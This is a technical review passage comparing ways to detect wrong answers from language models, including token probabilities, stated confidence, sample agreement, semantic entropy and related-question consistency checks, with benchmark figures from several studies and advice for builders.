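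A reasoning model's answer tokens come after a chain of reasoning that has usually already determined the answer, so their probability is P(answer | question, reasoning). A builder wants P(answer | question), averaged over all the chains the model might have written. Merdjanovska and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks with reasoning off and then on. With reasoning on, the AUROC of the label's probability fell from 0.623 to 0.529, barely better than guessing. The AUROC of agreement among four sampled labels rose from 0.573 to 0.622, probably because each sample writes its own chain. The AUROC of stated confidence hardly changed (0.661 and 0.659). None of these is a strong detector, but token probability should no longer be the default baseline when the model reasons first.

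### Which providers return probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every token probability. Access to these probabilities through commercial interfaces is patchy and keeps changing. The most specific accounts of it come from developers' posts on the providers' forums.

According to a reply in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI's reasoning models had not returned token probabilities since o1-preview ("logprobs" are the logarithms of the probabilities). Some later models return them if the developer switches reasoning off. The developer who opened *GPT-5.1/5.2* got them that way, but received an empty list after turning on Structured Outputs, which forces replies into a fixed format. This affects many classification systems, which use the option to make labels easy to read. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user got the 20 most probable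 tokens at each position from GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, but a similar request to GPT-5.4-mini failed. GPT-4.1 nano, an older model that does not reason, returned token probabilities in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock service as returning none, but these users' reports show that some OpenAI models do.

Google, by contrast, announced token probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but access has since become less reliable. The thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describes an error message saying that the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews did not support them, though the same request had worked before. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that neither model returned them on two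 Google services, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Google's newer Interactions API leaves out the settings for requesting them, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. After almost a year of trying to rely on them, one user in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* called access "very, very inconsistent".

A builder should therefore send a test request with the exact model, reasoning setting and output format they plan to use, and should have a fallback signal already fitted that needs no probabilities. If a provider returns probabilities only with reasoning off, the builder may still be able to get P(True) by having the model answer with reasoning on, then judge the answer in a separate call with reasoning off. The builder has to measure how well these judgments rank the answers, since the judge is in effect a weaker model.

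### Asking the model for a number

Stated confidence works with any provider and uses a few extra tokens. Its main weakness is that the number depends on how the builder asks for it.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this in an audit, fixing their hypotheses and pass rules in advance. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, including the largest with and without instruction training. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets: facts about well-known things, facts about obscure ones, SimpleQA's deliberately hard factual questions, school arithmetic, easier competition mathematics, and harder competition mathematics. Human review of 200 automatic grades agreed with 195 of them.

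The models gave their confidence in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from CERTAIN to NO_IDEA, and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. If a model has one underlying confidence, all three formats should rank the questions in roughly the same order. The researchers required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and the answer-or-pass choice, and −0.07 between numbers and the answer-or-pass choice.

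Part of the reason is that the numbers hardly varied. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and a nearly constant signal cannot correlate with much. But the disagreement is also real. Under the scoring rule, answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should never pass. These models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. The 7-billion-parameter model without instruction training used almost only two of the five labels, so the audit could not run its planned comparison with the instruction-trained version. These Qwen2.5 models are small and no longer recent, and larger models may be steadier. Still, a threshold fitted to one confidence prompt may not work with another.

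The narrow range of stated numbers also limits the choice of thresholds, as the earlier example of Qwen3-32B and its eight values showed. Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same clustering in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on as well as off, and on a scale from 0 to 9 as well as from 0 to 100. Their remedy uses the probabilities of the digits. If the model writes a two-digit confidence, the score becomes

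Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d), summed over d from 0 to 9.

Suppose a model states 95% after giving 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3 for the tens digit, then 5 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2 for the units digit. Its score is 87 + 4 = 91. A model that was 99% sure of the 9, with the same units digit, scores 93.9. Both stated 95%, and the weighted version separates them. (The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true.)

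On the sentiment task where plain stated confidence had to reject 39.7% of the answers to reach 98% accuracy, the weighted version had to reject 28.1%. The gains were smaller when averaged over the four tasks. The area under the accuracy–rejection curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736, and AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670. Averaging four sampled confidences gave about the same area (0.734) but used 6.8 times the tokens of a bare label, compared with 1.7 times for the weighted version. Asking for the two most likely labels with a confidence for each gave a higher AUROC, 0.689, and needs no access to probabilities, but its scores cluster almost as badly as the plain ones.

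### Low calibration error without any information

Like the forecaster who always predicts the usual weather, a signal can have a low calibration error merely by staying close to the average accuracy. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), can be split to show the problem. Sort the answers into groups with similar confidence. Let w be a group's share of all answers, c its average confidence, a its accuracy, and A the accuracy over all answers. Then, apart from small differences within groups,

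Brier score = Σ w(c − a)² − Σ w(a − A)² + A(1 − A).

The first sum is reliability, which measures calibration error. The second is resolution, which measures how much the groups' accuracies differ from the average. The last term depends only on how often the model is right, so the choice of signal doesn't affect it.

In the earlier example, 800 of 1,000 answers were right. A signal that gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 has no calibration error, but its resolution is zero because there is only one group, so no threshold can reject some answers and keep others. Its Brier score is 0.160. A second signal gives 0.99 to the 700 high-confidence answers, of which 90% are right, and 0.70 to the other 300, of which 56.7% are right. It is overconfident in both groups, by an average of 0.103, but its resolution is 0.023 and its Brier score is 0.148, which is better than the first signal's. Rejecting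 the 300 lower-confidence answers raises accuracy on the remaining answers from 80% to 90%.

Miscalibration is also easier to repair than a constant signal. With some labelled answers, a builder can replace 0.99 with 0.90 and 0.70 with 0.567, which removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score to 0.137. Replacing the constant signal's value doesn't help, because every answer would still get the same confidence.

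Ghosh and colleagues predicted that agreement among ten samples would be the best calibrated of their signals. Their first comparison used different questions for different signals, and the calibration errors were statistically indistinguishable, at 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for agreement. The table below gives their figures for the 842 questions that had every signal, and adds resolution, Brier scores and a third signal, the internal probe. The models answered 28% of those questions correctly. Stated confidence here means the five labels, converted to fixed numbers and then recalibrated. The probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal state, after the question but before the model writes anything, to predict whether the sampled answers will disagree.

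| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sample agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

With 28% accuracy, a perfect signal would have a resolution of 0.202. Sample agreement reached about a third of that and stated confidence about a sixth. In nine of the ten pairings of model and question set behind these numbers, recalibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.50, so a rule that accepts only answers above 0.50 would have rejected all of them. This ceiling also distorted the audit's attempt to sort disagreements between the signals into meaningful types. The audit counted 86 cases of low stated confidence with high agreement and only nine of the reverse, mostly because it used 0.50 as the cutoff. Its hypothesis that the disagreements form meaningful types failed because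 the types did not recur from one pairing to the next.

Some of the resolution in the table comes from mixing tasks. Raw stated confidence and raw probe scores barely correlated (0.086), but recalibrating within each pairing raised the correlation to 0.83, mostly because some pairings are harder than others. Knowing that a question comes from a hard set adds to resolution over the pooled 842, but it doesn't help a builder with one model and one task. Within a single task, stated confidence may be even less informative than it appears in the table.

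On factual questions, the probe could predict disagreement very early in the network, on average 7% of the way through the layers, compared with 28% on mathematics. But in nine of eleven factual cases, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did as well as the probe at that depth. A builder with access to a model's internals should run the same comparison before trusting a probe. The audit is good evidence that ten samples beat asking these models how sure they are. It did not test token probability, which requires no extra samples, so it doesn't show whether ten samples beat that too.

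### Repeating the question

Sample agreement and semantic entropy both need one extra call per repeat, and semantic entropy also has to group the answers. In the version Wang and Zhang describe, a small language-inference model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. This takes two checks per pair, or 20 checks for five answers and 90 for ten.

Entropy computed from the repeats alone has a flaw for error detection, because it ignores the answer being checked. If ten repeats all give the same date, the entropy is zero, even when the answer shown to the user gave a different date. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of the same flaw in a related measure, the share of pairs of reworded questions that get the same answer. Qwen3-8B answered D to an easy algebra question whose correct answer was B, then answered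 B to all seven rewordings. The measure is at its maximum, although all seven replies contradict the original answer. Comparing each repeat with the answer being checked avoids this problem.

Wang and Zhang's benchmark of June 2026 suggests that this has some practical effect. They tested 24 methods that need no token probabilities on four models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini) and four datasets. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA have free-text answers, and TruthfulQA was used as a multiple-choice test. They used 500 questions from each dataset, and methods that repeat the question took five samples. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.761 on the free-text datasets. SelfCheckGPT, which measures how far the samples contradict the answer being checked, reached 0.783, the best of the eleven sampling methods. All eleven scored between 0.756 and 0.783, so the choice of formula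 made little difference.

The larger differences lay between families. The table gives average AUROC, with a dash where a method does not apply.

| Method | Free text | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence after reasoning | 0.722 | 0.758 |
| One stated distribution over candidate answers | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| The same distribution, averaged over five runs | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.761 | 0.692 |
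| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.765 |
| Ten agents that answer and deliberate | 0.787 | 0.734 |
| T3 | – | 0.858 |
| UF Calibration | – | 0.856 |

To get a stated distribution, the prompt asks for several candidate answers with probabilities that sum to one, including a "none of the above" option for free text. A single call with this prompt did slightly better than semantic entropy with five samples, and five calls did much better than either. Many comparisons leave out the single-call baseline, although it takes little compute. SteerConf asks the same question under prompts that push the model towards more or less caution, then multiplies the average confidence by measures of how stable the confidence and the answer were. T3 has the model argue for every option in writing before it distributes its confidence. UF Calibration combines the spread of the sampled answers with a test of whether the model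 returns to an option after the prompt replaces it with "all other options are wrong".

No method was best in every setting. SteerConf had the best average on free text but was unremarkable on multiple choice. The five-run distribution was best on TriviaQA, and SteerConf was best on HotpotQA. On CoQA, the best method was distractor-normalized confidence, which lowers a stated confidence when rival answers also get high ones. The best method also varied by model. It was SteerConf for the two Qwen models, the five-run distribution for DeepSeek, and a simpler version that asks for the two most likely answers for GPT-5-mini. The top averages on free text are within a point of one another, which is too close to choose between them with 500 questions per setting. More elaborate methods were not necessarily better. One that compares chains of reasoning step by step scored 0.698 on free text but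 0.502 on multiple choice, which is equivalent to guessing.

The five-run methods choose their answer from the samples, so they do not score exactly the same answers as the methods that judge a fixed one. Average accuracy was close across the methods, but a builder who must screen an existing answer should measure the fixed-answer version.

These 24 methods leave out token probability by design. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) included it among 21 methods tested on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 with trivia, school arithmetic and programming tasks. Deg and EigV, two scores computed from how closely the sampled answers resemble one another, did best overall, but results varied with the task and with whether the model reasoned first. In Wang and Zhang's benchmark, the same two scores averaged 0.782 and 0.776 on free text, well behind repeated stated confidence.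 These differences, and the earlier finding that a single-pass score could match repeated sampling, are reasons to distrust any general ranking. Where the model answers directly and its probabilities are visible, sampling may mostly re-estimate a number the builder already has.

### When a signal measures difficulty

A signal can do well in a test by recognising hard questions rather than wrong answers. To separate the two, Bao and colleagues gave eight open-weight models 500 questions from each of two sets of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC, and defined a question's difficulty for one model as the share of the other models that got it wrong. This measure agreed moderately with human difficulty ratings (rank correlations of 0.354 and 0.535).

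They then correlated each signal with difficulty. Some signals were available for only four of the eight models, so comparisons between rows are rough. The last column is averaged over both sets and covers only questions that the scored model answered correctly.

| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among seven rewordings | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.486 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.437 |
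| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.535 |
| Average uncertainty per token | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.142 |

The last column matters most for error detection. Among correct answers, the first three signals still rose with difficulty, so screening with them will tend to reject correct answers to hard questions. For instance, Qwen3-8B solved a HARP problem that three quarters of the reference models got wrong. On seven rewordings of the problem, it chose the right option twice, chose a wrong one three times, and twice gave no answer the program could read, so a consistency check would have rejected its correct original answer. Token uncertainty's weak correlation with difficulty doesn't show that it detects errors poorly, because Bao and colleagues weren't measuring the model's own mistakes in this comparison.

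Solution length tracked difficulty about as well as disagreement among seven rewordings did. It requires no extra computation and is available even when the provider hides the probabilities. Length therefore belongs in the baseline, because otherwise a related-question check can get credit for detecting that a question is hard, which the token count already shows. The link between difficulty and disagreement among rewordings also held outside mathematics, for each of three models on each of three tests, covering general knowledge, reading and deduction.

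Difficulty does matter when the system can pass a question to a stronger model, but the hardest questions are not always the best ones to pass on. In a sample of 200 questions, GPT-5.4 beat the average of two smaller models by 46 points in the second-hardest band, 33 in the hardest and 31 in the next easiest. On the easiest questions it did 6 points worse. Bao and colleagues therefore passed on only the questions with middling consistency, using GPT-5.5 as the stronger model. This improved accuracy over the best alternative rule by 4.4 points in one of four settings and by 0.7 or less in the others, so the idea is plausible but far from established.

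### A rule for choosing

The table gives a starting point for each combination of access and answer type. Each is a candidate to test on the builder's own labelled answers, because no published ranking has held across models and tasks.

| Access | Labels, options and numbers | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities visible, no reasoning first | Probability of the tokens that carry the answer, with P(True) | P(True) and length-corrected probability, with agreement by meaning over five repeats |
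| Probabilities visible, reasoning first | P(True) in a separate call, with agreement over five repeats | P(True) in a separate call, with agreement by meaning over five repeats |
| No probabilities | Stated distribution over the options, averaged over five runs | Stated distribution over candidate answers, averaged over five runs, or agreement by meaning if the answer is already fixed |

The baseline should start with token probability, P(True), one stated distribution and answer length, which together need at most two short calls beyond the answer itself and can be combined with a logistic regression. If the digits of a stated confidence come with probabilities, the probability-weighted average should replace the stated number. The builder then adds repeated queries and keeps them only if they improve coverage at the tolerable risk on fresh answers. For free text without probabilities,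 Wang and Zhang's averages suggest that going from one stated distribution to five is often worthwhile (0.771 for one, 0.825 for five). The extra queries may well not be worthwhile for short answers from a model that doesn't reason first.

Candidate baselines should be compared on resolution or coverage at the target risk. Calibration can wait, because the regression corrects it at the end. The baseline must be refitted whenever the model, the reasoning setting or the wording of the confidence prompt changes. In the Qwen2.5 audit, changing only the format of the confidence question produced an almost unrelated ranking of the answers.

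## Scoring an answer by related questions, and how it compared with confidence

The builder now needs a consistency score to compare with the confidence baseline. Methods for scoring consistency have several names, including metamorphic testing, a software engineering term for checking a program by comparing its outputs on related inputs. According to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), these methods assume that a model's made-up answers will not stay consistent across a series of related questions.

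### From one answer to a score

Suppose a model has read a company's annual report and answered "Yes" to "Did revenue rise in 2025?" The table shows questions a builder could ask next.

| Kind | Question | Reply that fits "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Was revenue higher in 2025 than in 2024? | Yes |
| Negation | Did revenue fall or stay flat in 2025? | No |
| Parts | What was revenue in 2024? What was it in 2025? | The second figure is larger |
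| Consequence | Was 2024 the company's best year for revenue so far? | No |

The questions about parts get to the answer in a different way, so they may expose an error that the model would repeat if the question were only reworded. For the question about a consequence, a "Yes" contradicts the original answer, but a "No" supports it only weakly, because revenue could have fallen in 2025 even if it had peaked before 2024.

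Each question should go to the model in a fresh conversation that contains the annual report but not the first answer. Otherwise the model may stick to what it has already written, and its agreement would be weak evidence that the answer is right. A low temperature also helps, because it makes disagreement more likely to come from the change of question than from random word choice. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) tested their method, MetaQA, with GPT-3.5 at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.7, and it worked best at the low end.

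Next, the builder decides whether each reply fits the answer being scored. Exact matching is enough for labels and numbers, but comparing sentences takes a small natural-language-inference model or a prompt to a larger model.

Some of the generated questions will be invalid. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, give an example in which a model correctly concludes "I own a car" from "My car has four wheels". If "car" is replaced with "vehicle" in the premise, the model is right to change its answer to "Unknown", because a four-wheeled vehicle may be a quad bike. A check that expected the same answer would count this as an inconsistency. Zhou and colleagues reduce the problem by starting from a logical formula for each premise. They rewrite the formula with a rule that preserves its truth, such as the one that turns "all birds can fly" into "anything that cannot fly is not a bird", and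 then translate the result into English.

Filters for ordinary questions are looser. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and keep a rewording only if its similarity to the original is between 0.6 and 0.95. This removes near copies and questions whose meaning has drifted. Paleka and colleagues use another model call to reject invalid questions, such as a "negation" that is not the true opposite. They also rank pairs of events by relevance to avoid combining unrelated ones, such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. The builder should discard invalid questions before looking at the replies, because almost every answer will pass if a reply that doesn't fit counts as a reason to doubt the question.

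The simplest score is the share of valid related questions whose replies fit the answer. Two fits out of two and ten out of ten both score 1.0, although ten out of ten is stronger evidence. Adding one imaginary fit and one imaginary misfit to each count lowers the scores to 0.75 and 0.92.

Scoring an answer by the share of related replies that fit it also gives every kind of question the same weight. Suppose that, on labelled answers, the replies about parts fit 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A fit then multiplies the odds that the original answer is right by 2.25, and a misfit divides them by 6. If the reply about the consequence fits 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, a fit multiplies the odds by only 1.1. With enough labelled errors, the builder can enter each kind of question separately into the logistic regression and estimate its weight from the data.

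When the replies are probabilities, the score should reflect how badly they conflict. For an event and its negation with forecasts p and q, Paleka and colleagues use

violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

which is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster in a standard simulated market. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 give 0.010, the level at which they count a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057, even though both pairs miss a total of 1 by the same 0.10. Near the ends of the scale a gap of 0.10 is a much larger disagreement, since it can be the difference between a 1% chance and an 11% chance.

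### Accuracy among the consistent answers

Khan and Fu published an early test of consistency checks in 2024, on vision-language models since superseded. The model under test first answers a question about an image. A second model uses the image and that answer to write up to five related questions. The first model then answers those questions, and the consistency score is the share of its replies that agree with the original answer. Even a question writer with about 200 million parameters could pick out risky answers from a model with 11 billion.

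The question writer is not given the original question, so many of its questions are not rewordings of it. For the answer "water" and a picture of surfers, it generated "where is the surfboard?" and "what is the man surfing on?" A model that had wrongly answered "water" to a different question about the picture could still answer "water" to both of these and pass. Khan and Fu acknowledge that many of the questions are not valid rephrasings but report that the method works anyway.

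The paper's main evidence is a table of coverage at fixed levels of risk. The figures below are for BLIP, a model with about 200 million parameters, on OK-VQA, a set of 5,000 image questions that require outside knowledge. Within each group, the system accepts answers in order of confidence, measured as the probability of the model's top answer. For about 40% of the questions, all five replies matched the original answer.

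| Tolerated risk | Coverage, all questions | Coverage, fully consistent group | The same answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| 40% | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

The first three columns are from Khan and Fu. The last is not in their paper and is the third column multiplied by 0.40, the share of questions that are consistent. At 20% risk, the system can answer 44% of the consistent questions, or about 18% of all questions. Using confidence alone, it can answer 25% of all questions at the same risk. As a hard filter, the check therefore reduces coverage at every risk level in the table.

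Consistency could still be useful, because a system could apply a stricter confidence threshold to the inconsistent answers instead of rejecting them all. That would help only if consistency separates right from wrong answers that have the same confidence, which we can't determine from the table. Suppose the check is redundant and only tends to pass high-confidence answers. Out of every 100 questions, confidence alone accepts 25 at 20% risk. If 18 of those 25 were among the 40 consistent questions and the other seven were among the remaining 60, coverage within the consistent group would be about 44%, as in the table. Khan and Fu do find that more consistent groups contain more high-confidence answers, as we would expect from a redundant check.

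They also point out that consistency and confidence rank the questions differently, with many low-confidence answers in the most consistent group. Consistency can't add anything to confidence unless the rankings differ, but a difference alone doesn't show that it does, since a random shuffle would also produce one. Their examples include wrong answers with high confidence and low consistency, the cases a second signal should catch. To know whether these examples are typical, a builder would need to count how many right answers with the same confidence also fail the check.

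Consistency was a poor screen by itself. At 40% risk the system still had to reject 5% of the fully consistent answers, so slightly more than 40% of that group must have been wrong. On AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool image models, keeping only the consistent answers did little to improve coverage. At 40% risk, coverage was 0.51 for all questions and 0.53 for the consistent ones. At 30% risk, it was 0.09 for all questions and 0.04 for the consistent ones. A second signal would have been most valuable on AdVQA because it has many high-confidence errors.

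Correlations are stronger in forecasting, but Paleka and colleagues measured them across whole forecasters, such as GPT-4o with a particular prompt, rather than across single forecasts. Their check on conditional probabilities correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions they generated from news articles. The negation check correlated at 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, so the choice of check matters a lot.

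Some of the link between consistency and forecasting accuracy reflects general ability. Error rates on a college-level knowledge exam correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. All ten consistency checks together, scored by the trader's profit, correlated with accuracy at 0.62 and 0.49. A second scoring method, which counts how many standard deviations a set of forecasts is from consistency, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. These results can help someone choose between forecasters when the events are years away, but they can't help screen a single forecaster's output.

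Even within one forecaster, violations could correlate with errors without adding any information to the forecast itself. Error is usually measured as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. For a well-calibrated forecast of p, the expected error is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at a forecast of 0.6 and 0.05 at 0.95. If forecasts near 0.5 also violate the checks more often, this alone will produce a correlation. To show that violations add information, a test has to compare forecasts that are equally far from 0.5.

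In an experiment closer to this level, Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to fit its forecasts on related questions, choosing the adjustment that a profit-seeking trader would make. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not reliably more accurate. This weakens the case for using consistency to correct forecasts, though a conflict between two forecasts could still justify sending both to a person. Paleka and colleagues also cite an older study by Raj and colleagues (2023), which found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on the TruthfulQA questions.

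### Checks that compete with token probability

A consistency check that clearly beats a confidence score on AUROC must contain information that the score lacks, as long as higher confidence never means lower accuracy. Without such information, the check's results would depend only on the score and chance, so it couldn't rank answers better than the score does. A check that ranks answers worse than confidence overall can still add information, because it may separate right from wrong among equally confident answers.

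Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, compared token probability with a check that needs only one extra call to the model under test. They ask the original question again but supply the first words of the answer, such as "I am not sure but it could be" or "It must be". A language-inference model then scores how much the new answer contradicts the old one. They tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that is long out of date.

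On 3,610 questions from NQ-open, a set of real search queries, the "I am not sure" opening gave an AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.680 for the answer's log-probability. The "It must be" opening scored 0.723, and a combination of the two scored 0.726. By the argument above, this is good evidence that the check added information beyond log-probability on these questions. The result was much weaker on 5,949 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. "It must be" scored 0.746 against 0.739 for log-probability, and the other two versions scored below log-probability. Without labelled data, a builder would not have known which opening to use.

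Many wrong answers also passed the check. In a preliminary experiment on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, the model got 34.5% right. With the "I am not sure" opening, it repeated 87.5% of its right answers and 45.2% of its wrong ones, or about 302 right and 296 wrong answers, so nearly half of the repeated answers were wrong. Among these repeated answers, the change in the answer's probability under the new prompt was almost no help in telling right from wrong, with an AUROC mostly around 0.5.

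In *Decompose and Compare Consistency*, Yang, Yan and Agrawal (2024) tested a method called DeCC on three vision-language models that newer ones have since replaced. One model splits an image question into about four to six simpler ones, and the model under test answers them. Then either the model under test or a separate text-only model uses those answers to work out a new answer to the original question. DeCC trusts the original answer if the new one matches it. A combined version uses both reasoners and asks a second round of sub-questions when only one of their answers matches the original.

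The comparison covered six sets of image questions. Every signal had to give a yes-or-no verdict, so the Brier score is the percentage of answers the verdict gets wrong. Perplexity, one of the baselines, is the inverse of the length-corrected token probability. The first row follows from each model's accuracy.

| Verdict | LLaVA 7B | Idefics2 8B | InternVL 25.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every answer | 50.1 | 40.2 | 32.1 |
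| Perplexity below a threshold | 37.4 | 35.6 | 27.6 |
| Stated confidence above 80% | 50.1 | 42.8 | 37.4 |
| Agreement across four paraphrases | 34.3 | 36.4 | 32.0 |
| DeCC, model under test reasons | 36.7 | 30.8 | 26.8 |
| DeCC, text-only model reasons, two rounds | 31.3 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| DeCC, both reason | 31.4 | 30.5 | 29.1 |

The best version of DeCC lowered the score by 8.7%, 14.3% and 2.9% compared with the best existing method for each model. The gain was smallest for InternVL, the strongest of the three. The best version was different for each model, and any single version chosen in advance would have failed to beat the best baseline on at least one of them. Stated confidence was a very weak baseline. For LLaVA, it did no better than trusting every answer.

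The gain for InternVL came from one task, MathVista, which has mathematics questions about charts and figures. DeCC's error there was 23.8%, against 36.5% for perplexity. Averaged over the other five tasks, perplexity had the lower error, 25.8% against 27.4%. The MathVista gain still looks real, because none of the nine perplexity thresholds that Yang and colleagues tried got the error on that task below 35.4%. Working through sub-questions is a kind of step-by-step reasoning, and comparing the result with a quick direct answer plausibly catches slips in arithmetic or chart reading. Models that reason before they answer already do much of this step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison may help them less.

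Reducing each signal to yes or no puts confidence at a disadvantage. A builder can set a confidence threshold anywhere on the risk–coverage curve, for instance to accept only the safest 20% of answers, whereas a yes-or-no verdict gives only one point on that curve. The Brier score also treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, which few services would. The experiment therefore shows how the signals compare at only one operating point. On one task, DeCC took 6.9 seconds per question, compared with 0.22 for perplexity.

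### Does changing the question help more than repeating it?

Some methods have beaten only repeated sampling, the other way to use the same number of model calls. MetaQA asks the model to write several statements that mean the same as its answer and several that mean the opposite. It then asks separately whether each one is true. If the answer is right, the model should reply "Yes" to the first kind and "No" to the second. Each opposite reply scores 1, each "Not Sure" scores 0.5, and the average is the error score.

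One test question asks what percentage of their brains people use. The model answered about 10%, a popular myth, and mostly repeated it when asked again, so SelfCheckGPT, the repeated-sampling baseline, gave an error score of only 0.2. MetaQA had the model judge restatements of its answer, and the model rejected the versions that agreed with it. MetaQA's score was 0.75, even though one statement meant to contradict the answer, that 90% of the brain typically goes unused, actually restated the myth.

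With GPT-4o, averaged over three question sets, MetaQA flagged 50.4% of the wrong answers, and 69.9% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The figures for SelfCheckGPT were 30.6% and 62.5%. Both methods used a cutoff of 0.5, but a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing for each. In the brain example, SelfCheckGPT would also have flagged the answer with a cutoff of 0.2. MetaQA also did better at most other cutoffs, but each comparison used the same cutoff for both methods. AUROC would directly compare how well the two methods rank answers, without depending on a cutoff.

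MetaQA was not compared with a confidence baseline, and the most important one to add would be P(True). Asking the model whether each restatement is true, as MetaQA does, is close to asking the P(True) question several times without reading the probabilities. The model may have called the brain myth false because it was checking a claim instead of answering a question. If so, one direct question about the original answer would have caught the error. Testing P(True) would show how much of MetaQA's gain comes from the restatements.

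Tong and colleagues measure the effect of rewording separately from the rest of their method. They generate three rewordings of each question, sample eight answers to each, and compute semantic entropy over all the answers. They also improve the step that groups answers by meaning by combining exact matching, similarity of meaning and a language-inference model, then moving borderline answers between groups if that makes the groups more coherent. They tested Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 500 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from SQuAD, with the SQuAD questions run both with and without the passage that contains the answer. The table averages AUROC over these six settings.

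| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of the answer's tokens | 0.604 |
| P(True) | 0.727 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.705 |
| Semantic entropy with rewording | 0.696 |
| Semantic entropy with better grouping | 0.773 |
| Semantic entropy with both | 0.789 |

Rewording alone helped in three settings and hurt in three, and lowered the average slightly. Better grouping alone raised the average by 0.068. Combining the two added another 0.016, nearly all of it from two of Qwen's three settings, where the gain was about 0.05. P(True) did better than plain semantic entropy on average. On TriviaQA with Llama, it reached 0.864, close to the full method's 0.871, with one short call instead of 24 sampled answers. Tong and colleagues call rewording's contribution modest, which fits these figures.

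In a larger comparison from August 2026, *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam tested 16 models on six benchmarks covering common sense, arithmetic, statistics, short facts, long factual answers and code. Agreement across paraphrases had a lower AUROC than agreement across repeats on all six, by 0.009 to 0.034. Paraphrases are meant to reveal errors that repeats miss, but they also introduce small changes in meaning, and a reply that differs for that reason makes a right answer look wrong.

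Their own method puts a harmless sentence before the unchanged question. For example, they add a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collect thirty answers to the original question and thirty to versions with an added sentence, then measure how different the two sets are. The method beat repeated sampling on all six benchmarks, by 0.015 on long factual answers and by 0.079 on common-sense questions (0.722 against 0.643). It needs a second set of thirty answers, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

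Wu and colleagues left out token probability because closed models may not provide it and because it doesn't suit open-ended answers. Their only confidence baseline was the model's stated confidence, which scored between 0.490 and 0.542, close to guessing. Stated confidence reached 0.722 on free text in Wang and Zhang's benchmark, though with different models and questions.

### Tests on current models

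As of early December 2026, no published test appears to compare related-question consistency with a good confidence signal on 2026 frontier models. Wu and colleagues come closest, but because of the cost they ran the models with heavy reasoning on only one benchmark.

Other recent studies cover only part of the question. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested only repeated sampling, asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same 130 questions five times each. The spread of the answers detected errors with an AUROC of 0.80 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o made so few errors that the interval around its AUROC was wide, from 0.51 to 0.77. The main part of Ding's audit also used only repeated sampling. Ding found a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, but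 none was above 0.6.

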